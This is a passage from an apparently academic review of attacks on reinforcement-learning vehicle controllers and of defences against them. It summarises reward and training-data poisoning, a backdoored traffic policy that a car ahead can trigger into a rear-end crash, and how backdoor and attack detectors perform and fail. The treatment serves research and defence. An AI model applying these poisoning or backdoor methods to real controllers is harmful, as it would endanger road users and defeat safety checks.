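The simulated attackers may change every input a little. Physical spoofing, as in the laser attacks on real vehicles, changes a few inputs a lot. In symbols, where $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th input, the simulated attackers obey the first of these limits and a spoofer something more like the second:

$$\max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\} \le k$$

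Suppose the nearest car ahead is 120 metres away and a spoofer adds a false one at 8 metres. The distance input for that direction changes by 112 metres, which is 0.56 on a scale where 200 metres is 1, or about eleven times the limit of 0.05. The inputs for the other five neighbours and for the car itself stay correct. Because the policy receives only the nearest vehicle in each direction, the false car also replaces the real one in the observation.

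Unlike a laser, the simulated attackers can falsify the car's own speed and heading, which a vehicle measures largely with internal sensors. They can also shift the apparent positions of the vehicles in front, behind and on both sides at the same time, by exactly calculated amounts. Their nearest real counterpart is the malicious maintainer in the racing-car study, who hides code in the driving software. Laser attackers can also do things that the simulated ones can't, so success against one kind of attacker is weak evidence about the other.

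The training goal of these defences also doesn't suit spoofing. IGCARL and the criticality-aware policy learn to act alike on slightly different observations, which is sensible when a sensor reports a 40-metre gap as 45 metres. But when a spoofer adds a car, the observation may be identical to one caused by a real car, for which the policy should brake. In that case, a policy that uses only the current observation can't both brake for the real car and ignore the fake one.

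The model of Zhang, Chen and colleagues could describe this, since $B(s)$ may be any set of false reports, including the same traffic with one car added or missing. Their three-state example suggests that when a false report looks just like another true state, a policy without memory can be made more robust only by relying less on its observations, which would make it drive poorly at a junction. Information from other sensors or earlier moments would help. Neither of the two defence studies tested a set of reports with cars added or missing.

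The 26 numbers also describe vehicles that the car has already detected and measured, so a spoofed signal would first have to get through sensor fusion and tracking. An attack that writes directly into the observation skips these stages, so although it tests the policy severely, it gives a poor estimate of the risk on the road.

### Simulators and black boxes

These studies share two limits that Demontis and colleagues found in most of the literature. They test only in simulators and assume unrealistic access to the policy. Fan, Lei and colleagues call their attack in *Less is More* "black-box" because the attacker sees only the policy's inputs and actions. But they calculated the false readings with methods that use a neural network's gradients, which show how each input affects the output and normally require access to the network's internals. The zeroth-order attacks are closer to black-box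 because they use only inputs and outputs. Even so, they generally need to try many inputs on the policy, and an attacker at a junction gets only one attempt at a passing car.

The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) presents adversarial training as a direct solution to the gap between simulation and real driving. Zhang, Chen and colleagues are more cautious. They name sensing errors as one reason policies trained in simulators fail in reality, and say only that they believe their penalty could help.

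That hope is reasonable for small errors, which real sensors make all the time. A policy that doesn't switch from braking to accelerating because a distance is slightly off should drive better on any road. But real junctions also differ from SUMO in ways unrelated to false readings, such as drivers who hesitate, wave or jump the queue. The robust policies learned to be cautious in simulated traffic at one kind of junction, and their tests varied little besides traffic density.

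## Controllers corrupted during training

None of the attacks described so far changes the trained policy. An attacker with access to the training process can change what the vehicle learns, and the fault stays in the policy after the attack ends.

### How training lets an attacker in

Each training step records an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation, and the learning rule uses all four as if they were true. In the junction example, the left turn was worth 9 and the right turn 5. If an attacker changes the recorded reward for the left turn to −5 throughout training, the value of that turn settles at 4 (−5 plus 0.9 times the 10 for arriving). The finished policy then turns right even when the sensors are accurate and the left road is open.

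Clark and colleagues' robot returned to its route once the false input stopped. A controller corrupted during training cannot recover this way, because the wrong value has become part of its policy.

False observations corrupt training by attaching a reward to the wrong situation. If the sensors keep reporting an obstacle on an open road and the vehicle drives on unharmed, the controller learns that driving towards obstacles is safe. An attacker can also change the training environment, the subject of *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020). Demontis and colleagues include the learning algorithm's code among the things an attacker might alter.

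Developers usually train driving policies in simulators or on recorded drives, so the attacker needs access to a computer, a data file or a supplier rather than a laser at the roadside. Demontis and colleagues note that manufacturers may periodically update policies that are already in use, which may give the attacker more than one opportunity.

### Falsified rewards and a new destination

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studies attacks on learners that work from a fixed batch of records. Such a learner first estimates from the records how the world behaves and what brings rewards, then computes the best policy for that estimate. The attacker can read all the records and knows how the learner works. By changing only the rewards, and as little as possible, the attacker tries to make the learner adopt a chosen policy.

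If the learner uses a table, this is always possible, whatever policy the attacker wants. Ma and colleagues proved it by showing that every possible table of Q-values corresponds to exactly one set of rewards, so some set of rewards leads to any table the attacker has in mind. (The records must include every action in every state at least once.)

They also calculated how large the changes have to be. If the attacker keeps the largest change to any single reward as small as possible, its size $c$ lies within these limits:

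$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)\,\Delta \;\le\; c \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\gamma)\,\Delta$$

$\Delta$ is the largest gap in value, in any state, between the best action and the attacker's chosen action, plus a small margin. At the junction, the gap between turning left and turning right is 4, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the largest change is between 0.2 and 3.8. Making a vehicle take a slightly worse road therefore takes only small changes, while making it drive off a bridge takes much larger ones, which are easier to notice.

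Ma and colleagues tried the attack on two simulated agents in a grid and on a simulated vehicle. The table gives the size of the changes as a share of the size of the rewards, both measured as the square root of the sum of squares.

| Test | What the attacker achieved | Size of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with one exit | A different route | 12% |
| Grid with two exits | The farther exit instead of the nearer one | 3% |
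| Simulated vehicle | A different destination | 0.6% |

The vehicle learned to drive to one spot when trained on 400 recorded steps of random driving. When trained on an altered version of those records, it learned exactly the policy the attacker wanted and drove close to another spot. The rewards typically had a size of about 5.6, and the attacker typically changed them by about 0.04.

The paper includes a vehicle sent to the wrong destination, but this vehicle is only a point that a force pushes around an empty plane, with no roads, traffic or obstacles. Its controller is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control method for vehicles whose response is proportional to the force. With this controller, the attacker can only choose a policy that the method could have produced from some reward formula of the usual form. The results don't cover deep RL, or a learner that collects its own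 data and could find out that the promised rewards never arrive.

A single test drive would expose this vehicle, because it goes to the wrong place every time. An attack that only made the route slightly longer would be harder to spot, since trained policies are rarely perfect. The observations and actions in the records are still true, so a developer who knows the reward formula could recompute every reward and look for differences. The learner in the study has to estimate the formula. Differences alone would not prove an attack, because developers often adjust rewards on purpose to speed up learning. Ma and colleagues confirmed in a small example that this practice, called reward shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged. They also found that an attacker can concentrate the changes in a small fraction of the records, which they expect to be harder to detect.

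### A small robot that learned to drive the wrong way

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Navigation on Duckietown Platform* (Hosseini, Houti and Qadir, 2023) used deep RL, specifically PPO, to train a simulated robot to follow a lane from camera images. Duckietown is an open platform of small self-driving robots for teaching and research. One attack slightly falsified the robot's observations, and another tampered with its rewards. The attacker therefore had to control part of the training loop, either the camera images or the scoring of the robot's driving.

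According to the project's page on the Duckietown website, the robot trained with falsified observations drove in circles, and the one trained with falsified rewards drove against the direction of the road. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that performance declined rapidly after the attack and that the robot strayed farther from the road than one trained normally. They leave tests with a real robot to future work. The robot had no range sensor, so the study is evidence about corrupted training in general, not about false distance readings.

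Anyone who watched either robot for a minute would see that something was wrong. Such an attack would probably only waste a training run, unless the vehicle keeps learning while in use or receives an untested update.

### A backdoor that a nearby car can set off

A backdoor is more dangerous because the vehicle passes its tests. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted one in a policy meant to reduce traffic jams. When people drive close together in a circle, small differences in speed grow into stop-and-go waves. Earlier experiments had shown that one well-controlled car can smooth these waves out. Wang and colleagues simulated this in SUMO, on a 230-metre circular track with 21 vehicles. Their deep RL policy controlled one car's acceleration using the positions and speeds of that car and the car ahead, and it removed the waves in about 50 seconds.

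The attacker in the study obtains this policy and its data, retrains the policy to misbehave when the sensed positions and speeds form a certain pattern, and gives it to the user. Later, the attacker drives the car in front and produces the pattern by changing speed. In one version, the victim's car then brakes and accelerates, which brings back the waves. In the other, which Wang and colleagues call an insurance attack, the victim's car speeds up and hits the attacker's car from behind, which in many countries makes the victim legally liable.

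The crash happened in all 20 runs, each with different starting traffic, though the true rate could be as low as about 86% with so few runs. The original policy braked in the same situation. When the pattern did not occur, the corrupted policy collected almost the same reward as the original, averaging 468.2 against 469.2 in the single-lane crash tests. The largest drop in reward in any experiment was 1%. The attack also caused a crash on a two-lane track.

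At the moment of the crash, the distance and speeds are real and nobody falsifies the sensor readings, so checks that compare one sensor with another, such as Nagata and colleagues' comparison of lidar with inertial data, would find nothing wrong.

The experiment tested only traffic moving at about the speed of a bicycle, and the policy received exact values from the simulator, whereas a real car would receive noisy ones. The attacker has to be a supplier, or someone who can swap the policy before delivery. Wang and colleagues chose patterns that resemble ordinary traffic so that the false training examples would not stand out. This suggests that another driver could set off the backdoor by accident, which would be bad for the owner but would also reveal the attack.

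### Looking for a backdoor before use

Ordinary test drives are a poor way to find such a backdoor, because the pattern may never occur. For the single-lane policy, testing a grid of inputs would probably work better. The policy takes three numbers, the two speeds and the gap, so trying 100 values of each gives a million combinations. A computer can run a small network on all of them in seconds and list every case in which the policy speeds up when it is about to hit something. The method soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. The two-lane policy also receives data on the cars ahead and behind in both lanes, which makes nine numbers and $10^{18}$ combinations.

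Wang and colleagues tried two standard checks from image classification, both of which rely on the network's internal activity being different when a backdoor is active. Neither could separate the triggering examples from normal ones. One check, which measures how clearly the data fall into two groups, gave 0.75 for the corrupted data and 0.74 for the clean data. The checks failed even though the data included the triggering examples, which an owner looking for an unknown backdoor would not have.

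Later methods suit RL better. Some reconstruct the trigger by searching for inputs that make the reward collapse, then retrain the policy to ignore it. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) does something similar for backdoors triggered by another player's behaviour, which is close to the situation on Wang and colleagues' track. It plans ahead to find sequences of opponent moves that make the policy perform badly, then steers the policy away from them. It counts any sequence with a low return as a trigger, so it may also find ordinary weaknesses, which a developer would also want to know about.

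Searching for low rewards works less well if the attacker keeps the rewards looking normal. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, compared methods against an attack of this kind. Two that reconstruct the trigger, BIRD and SHINE, recovered about 64% and 72% of the lost performance, while their own method recovered all of it. It doesn't search for a trigger at all but measures how far the policy's choices have drifted from normal:

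$$D_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

Here $p_{t,k}$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $k$ at step $t$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in normal operation. If an action's probability has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a rise to 0.4 in that action alone adds 8 to the score. Yu and colleagues found that corrupted policies drift slightly even when no trigger is present, so the method may reveal a backdoor before anyone uses it.

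They measured detection by the area under a curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen corrupted case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection. Their method's AUC was above 0.90 on four Atari games. When the drift persists, the program also replaces some of the policy's actions with the usual action for that moment. In Seaquest, the trigger cut the average game score from 1,663 to 141, and this correction brought it back to 1,656.

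It is hard to see how the correction would work on a road, because the program picks the usual action for the time since the start, regardless of the current situation. A car should not brake in the twelfth second just because cars normally brake then. The detection method is more promising, but it needs reliable records of normal behaviour, and Yu and colleagues say it may need recalibrating when conditions change. They have not yet tested it against attackers who deliberately keep the drift small.

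In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) train a statistical model on 20,000 episodes of the suspect policy's behaviour in a clean environment. While the policy runs, the model scores how unfamiliar the combination of situation and action is at each step. The method requires no access to the policy's internals. They test it on backdoors that the network has learned and on hard-coded ones, in which the network is clean but an extra rule in the software switches to a harmful policy when the trigger appears. The table gives the average AUC on three Atari games. STRIP and SCALE-UP are older detectors from image classification.

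| Detector | Learned backdoor | Hard-coded backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.900 | 0.482 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.841 | 0.476 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.826 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.868 |

The older detectors did no better than chance on hard-coded backdoors. SHINE remained effective, but it needs the complete episode before it can evaluate any step, and by then a vehicle may have crashed.

A detector with an AUC of 0.86 can still make frequent errors. Against a backdoor attack published in 2025, PolicyGuard caught 75% of the corrupted steps in one game and 80% in another, and it raised a false alarm on about 10% of the normal steps. At that rate, a vehicle that makes ten decisions a second would have about one false alarm every second, so it could not stop at each one. Guo and Huang also tested attackers who knew about the detector, in two games. The attackers' backdoors either failed to take hold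 or spoiled the policy's normal performance. This is encouraging, but the detector's designers also designed these attacks.

Both teams tested their detectors only on games. Guo and Huang's detector got much worse when they added strong random noise to the observations, especially in games where the policy receives a list of numbers rather than an image. A driving policy that receives distances and speeds from real sensors also gets a noisy list of numbers.

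## Guaranteed safe action choice and attack detection

Unlike adversarial training, which changes a policy before it is used, some defences run while the vehicle is moving and leave the trained policy unchanged. One picks the action with the best worst-case outcome, given how wrong the sensor readings might be. Another is a separate program that monitors the policy and raises an alarm when something looks abnormal. Both have performed well in simulators, but a vehicle that is too cautious about sensor errors may fail to reach its destination.

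### Choosing the action with the best worst case

Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added such a rule to a deep Q-network that had already finished training. Suppose the sensors report $o$, and each number $o_i$ in the report may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon_i$. The true state then lies somewhere in the set $B(o)$ of all states within those limits. An ordinary Q-learner takes the action with the highest value for $o$ itself. The new rule is

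$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_{s \in B(o)} Q(s,a)$$

The controller chooses the action with the highest worst-case value. An action's worst-case value is the lowest value it could have in any true state consistent with the reading.

In a made-up example, a vehicle approaches a pedestrian who seems to be standing beside its path. Based on the reported position, driving straight on is worth 10 and steering round the pedestrian is worth 8, so an ordinary Q-learner drives straight on. But if the reported position is slightly wrong, the pedestrian may be in the way, and driving straight on could be worth only 2, while steering round is always worth at least 6. Under the worst-case rule, the vehicle steers round. If the reading was right, it gets 8 instead of 10.

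In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a longer version of the study, Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) also limit how much the vehicle can lose by its caution:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s,a^*) \;\le\; \max_a Q_u(o,a) - Q_l(o,a^*)$$

Here $s$ is the true state, and $Q_u$ and $Q_l$ are upper and lower limits on an action's value over all of $B(o)$. If no action in the example can have a value above 10, the vehicle loses at most 10 − 6 = 4, wherever the pedestrian really is. The controller can calculate this bound without access to the true state.

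Giving each input its own limit avoids the problem with units in the left-turn studies. An engineer can allow an error of half a metre in another vehicle's position and none in the controlled vehicle's destination. For ordinary sensor noise, Everett and colleagues suggest a limit of two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of errors. At ten readings a second, an error would still exceed that limit about once every two seconds.

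### Calculating the worst case quickly enough

The set $B(o)$ contains infinitely many states, and finding the exact minimum for a neural network is too slow for a moving robot. Lütjens and colleagues therefore calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum by passing the whole range of possible inputs through the network, layer by layer.

A typical unit in the network passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If a unit's input can range from −1 to 3, the method replaces the unit's bent graph with two straight lines, one above it and one below. The lower line falls to −0.75, although the unit's real output is never below 0. These gaps add up over the layers and make the final number too pessimistic, especially when the range of inputs is wide.

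This shortcut is fast. In the 2020 version, the calculation took about 2 milliseconds for all 11 of the robot's actions on a desktop processor, compared with 0.3 milliseconds for the plain network. Everett and colleagues also tried a slower, more accurate calculation, which led to the same action as the shortcut more than 99% of the time when sensor errors were small.

### Avoiding a pedestrian

Lütjens and colleagues tested the rule in a simple simulation of a robot among pedestrians. The robot moved at 1 metre per second and chose among 11 changes of heading. It received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 for failing to arrive. Only the other agent's reported position was wrong, by up to 0.23 metres in the strongest attack.

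Under the ordinary policy, the robot collided more often as the errors grew. The worst-case rule reduced collisions and recovered much of the lost reward, and it lowered reward only a little in undisturbed runs. Each result is an average over 500 runs. In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, an attack cut the ordinary policy's average from 200 to 105, and the rule restored it to 200.

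The rule also reduced collisions when the other agent deliberately tried to run into the robot and all the readings were accurate, although nobody had designed it for this danger. The robot kept its distance because the rule allowed for a wrong position.

### When the assumed error is too small or too large

The guarantee holds only if the real error stays within the assumed limit. Suppose the vehicle in the pedestrian example can also stop, which is always worth 3. The table gives each action's lowest possible value for three assumed limits, again with made-up numbers.

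| Largest error assumed | Straight on | Steer round | Stop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 3 | Straight on |
| 0.5 m | 2 | 6 | 3 | Steer round |
| 2 m | −5 | 1 | 3 | Stop |

If the controller assumes an error of at most 0.5 metres and an attacker shifts the reading by 2 metres, the vehicle steers round the pedestrian and may get only 1, although the calculated minimum was 6. The calculation would not reveal the mistake. If the controller always assumes an error of up to 2 metres, the vehicle is safe from this attack but also stops for pedestrians who are nowhere near its path.

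The simulated robot behaved similarly. Its reward dropped sharply once the assumed error passed about 0.2 metres, and with a very large assumed error it "runs away" from the other agent and never reaches its goal. Covering the strongest attack, 0.23 metres, therefore meant assuming an error large enough to reduce the reward. Collision counts alone would not have shown this, because a robot that runs away rarely hits anything.

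Lütjens and colleagues attribute the problem to training, since a wide range of possible states includes many that the network rarely encountered, and its values for those are unreliable. They add that even perfect values would not always help, because every action available to a robot in a crowd may risk a collision.

The guarantee also applies only to the network's estimated values, which the researchers assume are correct. It covers one decision at a time, because the Q-values describe a future with accurate sensors and so don't account for an attacker who continues the attack. The rule works only with a finite set of actions, not with continuous steering.

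This defence is poorly suited to lidar spoofing, because a false car can change a measured distance by more than 100 metres. A controller that allowed for errors of that size would have to treat every road as possibly blocked.

Later work tries to guarantee the reward of a whole run. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, limit the attacker's total error over the run and calculate a reward that the policy will at least achieve. They deliberately add random noise to the readings, which makes a policy's average behaviour less sensitive to a small extra error. They score a run's total reward $X$ by

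$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta X}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[X]$$

With a negative $\beta$, the score penalises unpredictable results. At $\beta = -0.02$, a policy that always earns a reward of 10 scores 10, while one that earns 0 or 20 with equal chance scores about 9. Training with some risk aversion generally raised the guaranteed reward, especially against larger attacks, but too much made the policies overcautious and lowered it again. The tests used standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem, not vehicles.

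### Showing a drone the worst case

A cautious controller doesn't need to calculate a worst case for every action. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, simply gave the policy a more dangerous picture than its sensors reported. They simulated delivery drones on crossing and merging routes, about 65 per run, whose RL policy could only slow down, hold speed or accelerate. An attacker falsified satellite positions by up to 60 metres in each direction, so that other drones seemed farther away than they were. (Satellite positioning is not a range sensor, but the policy uses it to judge distances.)

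Before each decision, a filter moved the drones' reported positions towards each other by 70% of the largest possible error. The policy then acted as if these were the true positions. The table gives the average number of near-collisions (two drones coming within 100 metres of each other) per run.

| Real error, as a share of the maximum | Ordinary readings | Worst-case readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
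| 25% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The filter still removed most near-collisions when the real error was larger than it allowed for, even though its guarantee no longer applied. But a filter that allowed for only 10% error did little against errors of 25% or more, and one that allowed for 100% caused needless alarm when the readings were nearly right. Even a filter that allowed for 70% seems to have done harm when nothing was wrong, with eight near-collisions in 100 runs instead of two, although these counts are small. Zongo and Wei expect the extra caution to lengthen flights, but they did not measure this.

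They also tried leaving the readings alone and overriding the policy's action whenever a safety rule forbade it. This barely helped, even at a setting where the rule overrode almost every decision. They think the rule interfered with what the policy had learned, because the rule looked one second ahead while the policy had learned to resolve encounters over many steps. However, overriding can come with a formal guarantee. The filter that worked has no such guarantee, because it depends on the policy responding sensibly to danger, and nobody has proved that it always does.

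### Recognising an attack from the policy's behaviour

Attack detection doesn't require a known limit on the size of the error. *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, presents a detector that records the activity inside the policy's network during normal driving and rejects any decision whose activity falls outside that pattern. It learns only from normal driving, so it doesn't require advance knowledge of the attack.

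The tests used a highway simulator, in which a PPO policy received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and chose between changing lane, speeding up, slowing down and carrying on. Three attacks falsified these readings to make the car stop in its lane, keep accelerating, or swerve from lane to lane. The team trained 11 standard outlier-detection methods, each on 500 moments of normal driving. At the largest errors tested, eight of the 11 reached a perfect AUC of 1.00 on all three attacks, and the weakest reached 0.90.

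To test whether detection prevents crashes, they chose one of the best methods and allowed false alarms in 10% of normal steps. Crashes caused by the attacks fell steeply. However, the simulation ended at the first alarm, as if the car had safely reached the emergency lane. Runs last up to 40 steps, and if false alarms at different steps are independent, only about 1.5% of undisturbed full-length runs would finish without one. The car would therefore nearly always pull over, which would itself keep crashes low. With an AUC so close to 1, a setting with far fewer false alarms would probably have caught almost as many attacks, and it would have been a better test.

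Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, test an attack that is closer to false distance readings. Their simulated drone steered by a depth image made from lidar data, and the attacker altered that image for five steps in a row. The share of flights that completed an obstacle course fell from 97% to 35%. Part of that drop may be because the researchers also switched off a program that steers the drone away from obstacles. Without that program, an undisturbed drone completed the course in only 80% of flights.

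Their detectors examine how much each input contributed to the drone's decision, on the assumption that an attack makes these contributions unusual. A version that analysed every pixel was right in 80% of cases but needed more than ten seconds per decision. A faster version, which tracked 48 values from the middle of the network over ten steps, was right in about 90% of cases and took about 0.02 seconds, quick enough for use in flight.

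Xiang and colleagues developed an earlier detector for the kind of Q-learning route planner that Clark and colleagues attacked. Wu and colleagues describe its detection rates as high, but Hickling and colleagues put them at about 70%.

These detectors look for abnormal readings, so they are weak against spoofing. Readings calculated to confuse a network are usually abnormal, but a spoofed car may look just like a real one. Checking readings over time works better here. Wu and colleagues describe a method by Yang and colleagues that looks for breaks in a sequence of observations, such as a sudden jump in an object's path. It might still miss a spoofed satellite position that drifts slowly. Checking lidar against inertial sensors can expose a false signal even if it looks ordinary.

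These defenses do not help if the attacker does not alter the sensor readings but overwrites the steering command, as He and Mori did with their racing car. *ASGARD* (2026) describes a guard for RL-controlled drones that deals with corrupted actions after the policy has produced them.

### What to do after an alarm

Hickling and colleagues' drone stops when the detector raises an alarm, and they concede that there is "no real recourse" beyond that. Pintor and colleagues' car is meant to stop in the emergency lane, but they did not simulate this manoeuvre. It would be the hard part, because the car would have to cross traffic using the readings it had just rejected.

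Whether the vehicle should stop after an alarm depends on how often alarms are genuine. Suppose that a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and ignoring an attack does 50, so that stopping is worthwhile if at least about 2% of alarms are genuine. Suppose also that the vehicle is under attack in one moment out of a thousand and that the detector catches every attack. If the detector also raises false alarms in 10% of normal moments, only about 1% of its alarms are genuine, and the vehicle should drive on. If it raises them in 1% of normal moments, about 9% are genuine, and the vehicle should stop. A milder response can be worthwhile even when fewer alarms are genuine. If slowing down does 0.2 units of harm and prevents half the harm of an attack, it is worthwhile even with the worse detector.

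This calculation leaves out an attacker who wants the vehicle to stop. One of Pintor and colleagues' three attacks had that aim. They stress that their fail-safe differs from it because the car leaves the driving lane, but this difference disappears on a road without an emergency lane. The detector could even make such an attack easier, because the attacker would only need a reading odd enough to set off the alarm, rather than false readings that make the policy brake. Demontis and colleagues recommend judging detectors by how their safe stops affect safety and traffic, as well as by accuracy, delay, recovery and resistance to attackers who know about them. Neither detector study measured the effect on traffic or tested an attacker who knew about the detector.

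A vehicle can also respond without stopping. It can ignore the suspect sensor and rely on the others for a while, as Nagata and colleagues' vehicle does when its lidar and inertial sensors disagree, or it can continue more cautiously, like Zongo and Wei's drones. Everett and colleagues suggest adjusting the assumed error during operation, which would let a controller act more cautiously only when the readings seem unreliable, but they leave open how to do this without losing the guarantee.

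If a person is supervising, the vehicle can hand over control. Demontis and colleagues suggest a screen that shows the driver which parts of the scene the policy is reacting to, but they warn that an attacker may be able to manipulate that display too.

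## What sets reinforcement-learning controllers apart as targets

Most of the policies that researchers have attacked in simulators were trained with RL, but other controllers may be just as easy to mislead. Replacing an RL policy with another kind of controller helps only if the weakness comes from RL.

Ilahi and colleagues believe that RL creates security problems of its own. RL trains a policy to make a sequence of decisions, while most machine learning produces single predictions. It also gives an attacker more to tamper with, namely the observations, actions, rewards and learned model. Demontis and colleagues trace attacks on RL to older attacks on classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into categories. They add that RL's peculiarities make these attacks harder to adapt, and that researchers have tried only some of them on RL.

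The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning adds ways to corrupt a vehicle's controller during training, but that a trained policy shares nearly all its weaknesses with other controllers.

| Weakness | RL policy | Driver trained by imitation | Hand-written controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false obstacle can change the route | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Errors can build up from step to step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
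| Small, calculated errors can cause failure | Yes | Yes | Yes, for one walking robot in simulation |
| An attacker can corrupt the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| An attacker can falsify the reward | Yes | No | No |

### False rewards and training by interaction

A controller trained by imitation has no reward to falsify, though an attacker can corrupt the recordings of good driving that it learns from. In RL, a false reward can also do damage far from where the attacker planted it, because RL passes each reward back to the states that lead to it. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a false reward of 10 at the end of a dead-end street is worth about 5.3 at a junction six steps earlier. A vehicle may therefore turn into that street if the other roads are worth less than 5.3, even if every record from the junction is genuine.

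The choice of reward formula can affect a controller's resilience to attack even if nobody tampers with the reward. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes tests in which RL tuned two conventional controllers using several reward formulas. With one combination of controller and training method, two of the formulas led to fast learning but notably lower resilience under attack. An engineer who picks a reward formula for quick training may therefore make the controller less resilient without knowing it.

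An RL policy's actions also determine what training data it collects. If false readings early in training teach it to avoid an open road, it may rarely drive there again and so be slow to correct the mistake. RL methods counter this by trying some actions at random, but a controller trained on a fixed set of recordings does not have the problem.

Training by interaction can also make a vehicle more robust. *V-Max* (2025), a study of RL for driving, compares three simulated drivers that started from slightly wrong positions. The RL driver and a rule-based planner lost little performance. A driver trained by imitation lost much more, because it had learned only from good driving and could not recover from situations that never occur in it. The sensors were accurate in this test, so it does not show how the drivers would perform during an attack. But a vehicle that has just been misled is often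 in an unusual position, and an RL policy may recover better than one trained by imitation.

Backdoors work on RL but are not unique to it. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports a success rate of up to 83.5% with backdoored RL policies on a small real robot.

### Which moments matter

Another reason to treat RL separately is that its value estimates show when a mistake would be serious. A wrong turn in the junction example lowers the estimated value by 4, but on an empty straight road two steering settings may have values of 8.9 and 8.8, so the choice hardly matters. An attacker who can read these values can save false readings for the moments when they do the most harm.

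Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, used a value function to time their false images, so they needed fewer of them. Lin and colleagues also timed their false images in video games. Fan and colleagues describe the critical moments in driving as rare and dependent on the situation.

However, an attacker doesn't need the victim's values to find these moments. Ilahi and colleagues describe an attack that used its own model to predict the consequences of each possible interference. It needed only one false observation in TORCS, the racing simulator that He and Mori also used, and two in a pair of Atari games.

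Any vehicle has critical moments, whatever software controls it. A bystander can see, without access to the policy, that a car is more exposed while crossing a stream of traffic than while waiting at the kerb. The owner can also often keep the policy's value estimates from an attacker. PPO and SAC use these estimates only during training, so the vehicle doesn't have to carry them. A vehicle controlled by a deep Q-network does have to carry them, because the network uses them to choose actions.

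### Planners trained without reinforcement

RL policies that use neural networks share the networks' sensitivity to calculated errors in their input. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), one of the first studies of this, tested three RL algorithms on four Atari games. All the policies were vulnerable, though the deep Q-networks seemed more so. False images calculated for one policy also disrupted other policies trained on the same game, so an attacker may not always need access to the policy under attack. Kos and Song found calculated errors about ten times as effective as random noise.

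None of this shows that RL is to blame, because image classifiers have the same weakness. A better test is to attack learned drivers trained without RL. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) attacks four end-to-end planners that turn camera images into a planned path. Each planner scores a fixed set of candidate paths and picks the one with the highest score, much as a Q-learner picks an action. If a safe path and a dangerous one have close scores, a small error can make the planner pick the dangerous one, and nothing after this step checks the chosen path for safety.

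The attackers had white-box access and changed only the front camera's image, by too little for a person to notice. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision that was the vehicle's fault.

| Planner | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0 | 38.4 |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3 | 50.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5 | 45.0 |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9 | 25.8 |

The planners' overall scores for safety and comfort fell by 40% to 80%. Another attack used one fixed pattern, inserted digitally on the back of other vehicles, which is closer to what an attacker could print. It raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6% but hardly affected GTRS-DP.

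None of the four planners learned by RL. DiffusionDrive learned by imitating recorded driving (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *DiffusionDriveV2*). The GTRS planners learned from recorded paths and from scores for each candidate path (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025, *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*). These results are therefore strong evidence that sensitivity to calculated errors comes with learned driving in general. Yin and colleagues' takeover of robots trained by imitation supports the same conclusion.

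The collision rates don't measure how often a car would crash. The test scenes come from the NAVSIM benchmark, in which other traffic does not react to the planner. A real car would also plan again a moment later and might correct its mistake, or the attacker might mislead it again.

RL might even make a planner like DiffusionDrive safer. Zou and colleagues point out that imitation corrects only the candidate path closest to the human driver's, so many of DiffusionDrive's other candidates lead to collisions. Their second version adds an RL stage that penalises these candidates. If fewer candidates are dangerous, an attacker has less to gain by changing which one the planner picks. This is only a plausible guess, because Bouzidi and colleagues attacked only the first version.

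### Comparisons with hand-written controllers

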